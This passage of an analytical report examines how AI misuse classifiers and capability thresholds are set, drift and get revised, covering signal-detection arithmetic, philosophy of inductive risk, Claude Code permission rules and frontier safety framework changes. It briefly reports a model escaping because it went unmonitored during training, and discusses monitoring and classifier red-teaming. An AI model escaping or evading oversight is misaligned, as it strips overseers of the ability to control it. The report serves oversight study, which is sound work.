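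Liability works more slowly. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge give OpenAI a financial reason to report more users, but they can't explain why it began revising its criteria, since it apparently did so before the shooting. Victims can sue only if they can connect the harm to the company. That was possible at Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account, but it would be much harder after an attack by someone whose requests no classifier flagged.

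Liability is limited in the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If an epidemic did ten times as much damage as the developer was worth, even a perfect court could make it pay for only a tenth of the harm. Compulsory insurance would have the same limit unless the insurer could cover the whole loss.

The evidence therefore supports both effects, but a handful of decisions, mostly by one company, is too few to show which is stronger overall. Complaints seem to have loosened thresholds where false alarms were common and nobody had publicly demonstrated a serious miss. In one case, a demonstrated miss led to a tighter threshold within weeks.

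### Is "enough evidence" a value judgement?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid weighing harms. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence should be. Rudner thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

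The same argument applies to a safety team that declares a model to be below a capability threshold. The team has judged that the remaining chance of error is acceptable, including to people outside the company, even though its conclusion sounds purely technical. On Rudner's view, the team makes this judgement however independent or expert it is, so those people have a claim to know how it weighed the errors, and perhaps to take part in the decision.

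Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor needs more assurance to vaccinate a child than a vet needs to vaccinate a monkey. No single verdict would suit both, but each can apply their own standard to the same probability.

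For capability thresholds, this suggests having different people run the tests and decide whether a threshold has been met. METR and Anthropic did something close to this when METR published a range for how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and Anthropic decided whether its threshold had been met. A misuse classifier has to act without a person deciding each case, but its developer could publish the hit rate and false-alarm rate at several cut-offs and let someone else choose one.

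Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a statement about it. That may be right in theory, but producing a published estimate still involves many choices.

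Heather Douglas developed this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She studied research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours risks excessive regulation, while not counting them risks harm to public health. Some of these choices become part of the data before anyone calculates a probability.

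AI evaluations involve many choices like this, such as how to label dual-use biology questions or how to score a model that cheated. These choices change the measured error rates before anyone sets a cut-off. Douglas argues that when the evidence leaves a choice open, researchers should consider the consequences of error and be explicit about doing so. She doesn't conclude that they may report whatever suits their values.

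Jeffrey's separation is still useful, because a published range is easier to challenge than a verdict. But it leaves open who should receive the probabilities. If users chose the cut-off, they would have reason to set it too high, because they mainly experience the false alarms. Possible victims would have reason to set it too low, and developers would favour whichever setting suited their own interests. This is a reason to give the decision on the most dangerous capabilities to a public body that answers to both users and possible victims, with developers and outside testers supplying the error rates. The body would need to see how the testers labelled the doubtful cases, or it would adopt their value judgements without noticing.

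## Are thresholds chosen, or do they drift?

An explicit threshold has a stated cut-off, a stated reason and an owner, meaning a person or group who can change it and must answer for it. Many thresholds lack at least one of these, although people who argue over who should choose a threshold assume that somebody does. Programmers who approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts have a criterion, but few could say what it is or why they use it.

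Even an explicit threshold can drift away from what its owner intended. The threshold may move, for example when a developer rewrites a system prompt to change a model's tone and unintentionally makes it more likely to refuse. The cases may change while the threshold stays the same. Or people may change their definition of danger, so that the system has to detect something different.

### The same cut-off on different requests

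Suppose the makers of the invented chatbot classifier set its cut-off to flag 0.1% of safe requests, which puts it 3.09 standard deviations above the centre of the noise hump. Over the next year more customers use the chatbot for security work, so safe requests look slightly more alarming and the noise hump moves 0.3 standard deviations towards the cut-off. Nobody has changed the cut-off, but it is now only 2.79 standard deviations above the centre, and the false-alarm rate is about 0.26%. At ten million requests a day, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 26,000.

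The makers could return the false-alarm rate to 0.1% by raising the cut-off by 0.3. With the classifier's original d′ of 3, that would lower the hit rate from 46% to 35%, or about 12 more misses a day. Whether to do this depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but nobody makes that choice when the rate simply drifts. Raising the cut-off is better if a miss is as bad as 850 false alarms, but the makers should accept the extra false alarms if it is as bad as 10,000.

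A shift among attackers is harder to notice. If better disguises move the signal hump 0.3 standard deviations towards the noise hump, the hit rate again falls from 46% to 35%. But with only 100 harmful requests a day, the classifier raises about 12 fewer flags out of 10,000, which is well within daily variation.

Changing which requests count as dangerous can make a classifier look better without changing the classifier. The first classifier in this report flagged 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and 50 of 1,000 safe ones. Suppose its makers relabel 100 borderline requests from dangerous to safe, and the classifier had flagged 40 of them. Its hit rate rises from 90% to 96% (860 of 900), and its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8% (90 of 1,100). Overall, d′ rises from 2.9 to 3.1 because the classifier had missed most of the relabeled requests, and those misses no longer count against it.

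### Permissions that outlast the task

Claude Code users can add standing permissions, rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Nearly all of these users had in effect given blanket permission. About 5% of users let the agent run any command, and another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything a typed command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

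The prompts were protecting users less over time, even though Anthropic hadn't moved a cut-off. In Anthropic's trial, people who saw a dangerous command rejected it 13.6% of the time. If 48% of users never see the prompt, and dangerous commands are equally common for everyone, human review catches only about 7% of those commands.

Someone chose each rule, and the choice may have been sensible. People who catch so few dangerous commands lose little by turning the prompts off, and they avoid many interruptions. But a programmer may write a rule to get through one afternoon's work, and it then applies to every later task, including ones where a mistake would do far more damage.

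In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews commands. This mode ignores the broadest of these rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, and a user who leaves auto mode to do so may reactivate a blanket permission they had forgotten. An expiry date on each rule would prevent this.

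### Did Google tighten Gemini's filters?

Users complained in late summer 2026 that Google's Gemini app had begun refusing harmless requests, but the evidence is thin. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an anonymous blog post, relays complaints from Google's support forums that the app blocked ordinary fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The post attributes the refusals to an update of about 26 August, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". It also cites one user's tests, in which the filters let explicit images through, but it gives two dates for the tests, one of which is the day after the post was published.

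Complaints can't establish a false-alarm rate, because people don't post about the requests that went through. If the reports are accurate, a lower cut-off could explain the blocked stories but not the explicit images. The combination would suggest poor discrimination or separate filters for text and pictures. Anthropic, by contrast, announced and explained its revisions to Fable 5's classifiers, so people at least knew that they had changed and whom to ask about it.

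### Judges who see fewer dangers

Human judgement can drift without any update. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked the colour of each. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to judge innocuous ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect, and even when they told and paid people to resist it.

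These people lowered their criterion as the target became rarer, but under the expected-cost rule they should have raised it. People did raise it in the experiments on rare tools and in mammography, and they missed a larger share of the targets. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe the two results as opposite shifts of the criterion.

Feedback may partly determine whether people start missing rare targets or widen their definition of a target. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift towards missing rare targets was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. People who review flagged conversations for an AI company seldom find out whether a user was really dangerous, so they may behave more like the people who judged dots. If so, they could flag milder and milder conversations after the company drives most attackers away. If the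 company trains its next classifier on their labels, the classifier will learn the wider definition.

That is a conjecture, since these experiments didn't involve AI reviewers. It would be easy to test by slipping the same 50 old conversations into reviewers' work every few months and checking whether the verdicts change.

### Three years of revisions

Capability thresholds change in public, so outsiders can follow them more easily. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The reasons in this table come from Anthropic's change log, its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

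| Date | Change | What moved | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic: signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own lead to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Response | At the level first chosen, this ability doesn't call for the stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: a written case that a model is far enough from a threshold replaces preset tests and a fixed safety margin | Cut-off | Preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and nobody could predict the right margin |
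| April 2025 | OpenAI: persuasion leaves the framework, and nuclear and radiological risks move to a research list | Definition | Persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and nuclear work can't be fully studied without classified information |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: safeguards may be relaxed if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Response | Such a release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk |
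| May 2025 | Anthropic: its stronger security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Response | Few employees could steal a model, and theft isn't the main danger at this level |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: its own plans become separate from its recommendations for the industry | Response | Ambiguous test results, slow governments, and safeguards that one company can't achieve alone |
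| July 2026 | Anthropic: the research threshold doesn't count AI's help if overall progress is steady or slowing | Definition | The threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself |

Some revisions added thresholds or categories. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and the following month OpenAI made AI self-improvement a category of its own. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had made it voluntary, rather than compulsory, to test for the ability to spread disinformation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could read much the same research, so they probably disagreed about which harms belong in such a framework.

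A clarification can be hard to tell from a new cut-off. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that its research threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the policy. But for anyone who had read the old wording as doubling productivity, the threshold became much harder to reach.

In late May 2026 Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, which it found much harder to judge against that threshold than earlier models. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts, which is good practice. To judge the effect of the change, outsiders would also need to know what the company would have concluded about Mythos 5 under the old wording.

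In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework no longer suits the systems OpenAI is building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that had shown the growing risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model but still linked to the 2025 framework, so a Critical model had arrived before the planned update.

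The breach is an example of a practice staying the same while the cases it applies to change. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since adopted an explicit rule requiring monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

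### When a rival acts first

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets four conditions for relaxing OpenAI's safeguards in response to a rival developer. OpenAI would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The expected-cost rule gives this clause some support, because a miss does less extra harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

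If a rival's classifier catches 50% of attacks, OpenAI could go from catching 90% to catching 51% and still be more protective than the rival, so the real limit is the judgement about overall risk. A company might reasonably decide that a 5% increase in risk isn't meaningful, but if several companies each respond to the last one's relaxation, ten such increases compound to 63%. The cumulative increase in risk since the first relaxation would be a better measure than the effect of each step. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

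Anthropic's clauses about competitors work differently because they can only tighten its safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match or exceed their protection and to delay its own models until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if that would be no more expensive. The promise to delay requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless company would prevent it from applying.

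### Learning or loosening?

A company would be careless never to revise its first guess about a technology this new, and there is a good case that companies revised their rules because they learned from using them. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

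The argument that thresholds loosen under pressure rests partly on timing. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its stronger security standard had to cover in the same month that it first had to apply the standard. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds was becoming more difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. But it had already begun publishing the sabotage risk reports that it would have owed if a model had crossed the threshold.

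The reasons Anthropic gave for the February rewrite fit both readings. The first, which concerns the tests, was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, for example in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. The other two, slow governments and safeguards that no company could achieve alone, concern the burden of responding and don't make the models any less dangerous. A heavier burden can justify a higher cut-off under the expected-cost rule, but Anthropic bears much of that burden itself and only a small share of the harm from a miss.

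Williams and Freund concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, though they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They seem right about honesty, but the original commitment to pause gave less protection than it appeared to, because the company gave it up before the most demanding levels arrived.

If a company's first rules were deliberately cautious, it would mostly loosen them as it learned, so counting the revisions that loosened the rules can't show whether the thresholds drifted. A more useful record would show, for each revision, what the old rule would have required for the company's current and upcoming models, and what the company knew about those models when it proposed the change. A revision that affects no pending decision probably reflects learning, but the company needs a much stronger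 reason for one that removes an obligation due the following month.

The July 2026 change to Anthropic's research threshold does fairly well on this test. The new wording excludes only steady or slowing progress, and Anthropic's progress was speeding up. The company announced in November that it had met the threshold anyway. The timing still looks bad, because METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the change.

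A threshold also needs a clear owner. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If outsiders don't know who does the assessments, they can't easily tell whether the same people are still applying the same standard.

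### How to catch drift

A developer can detect much of this drift by keeping a fixed set of safe and dangerous cases and running every new version of an alarm on it. Combined with figures from everyday use, the results help to show what has changed:

| What changed | Result on the fixed test set | Result in everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off | The hit rate and false-alarm rate rise or fall together | The flag rate moves the same way |
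| Safe requests look more alarming | No change | The flag rate rises, and most of the extra flags are false alarms |
| Attackers disguise their requests better | No change | Hardly any visible change |
| The definition of danger | The same decisions get different error rates under the new labels | No change until the developer adjusts the alarm |

The set has to be large. If a lower cut-off raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.26%, a test on 1,000 safe requests would produce about three false alarms instead of about one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 requests, the count would rise from about 10 to 26. The developer should also keep the original labels and score each version against both the old and new labels, so that a change of definition isn't mistaken for an improvement.

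A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated as attackers find new methods, and it becomes too easy if the developer trains on it. The fourth row of the table therefore cannot replace the third, which requires fresh attacks. One remedy is for an outside tester to keep some cases hidden from the developer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for Claude Code's auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence of fewer misses, but Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the same change, so a lower cut-off could account for part of the gain. Publishing both error rates for each version, measured on the same cases, would remove that doubt.

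The last safeguard is a log of every threshold change, with the date, the old and new rules, the reason, the owner, and both error rates before and after. Anthropic's change log gives the dates and many of the reasons, but not the effect on decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that without such logs outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation.

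A log of changes also has to be complete. Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* quotes a complaint that OpenAI's 2025 list of changes didn't mention that safety tests were no longer compulsory for fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). The exemption in the framework is narrower than the complaint suggests, because it ordinarily applies only if the original model fell short of the High level and there is no reason to expect a significant gain in ability. A log entry stating the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change would have let readers judge it.
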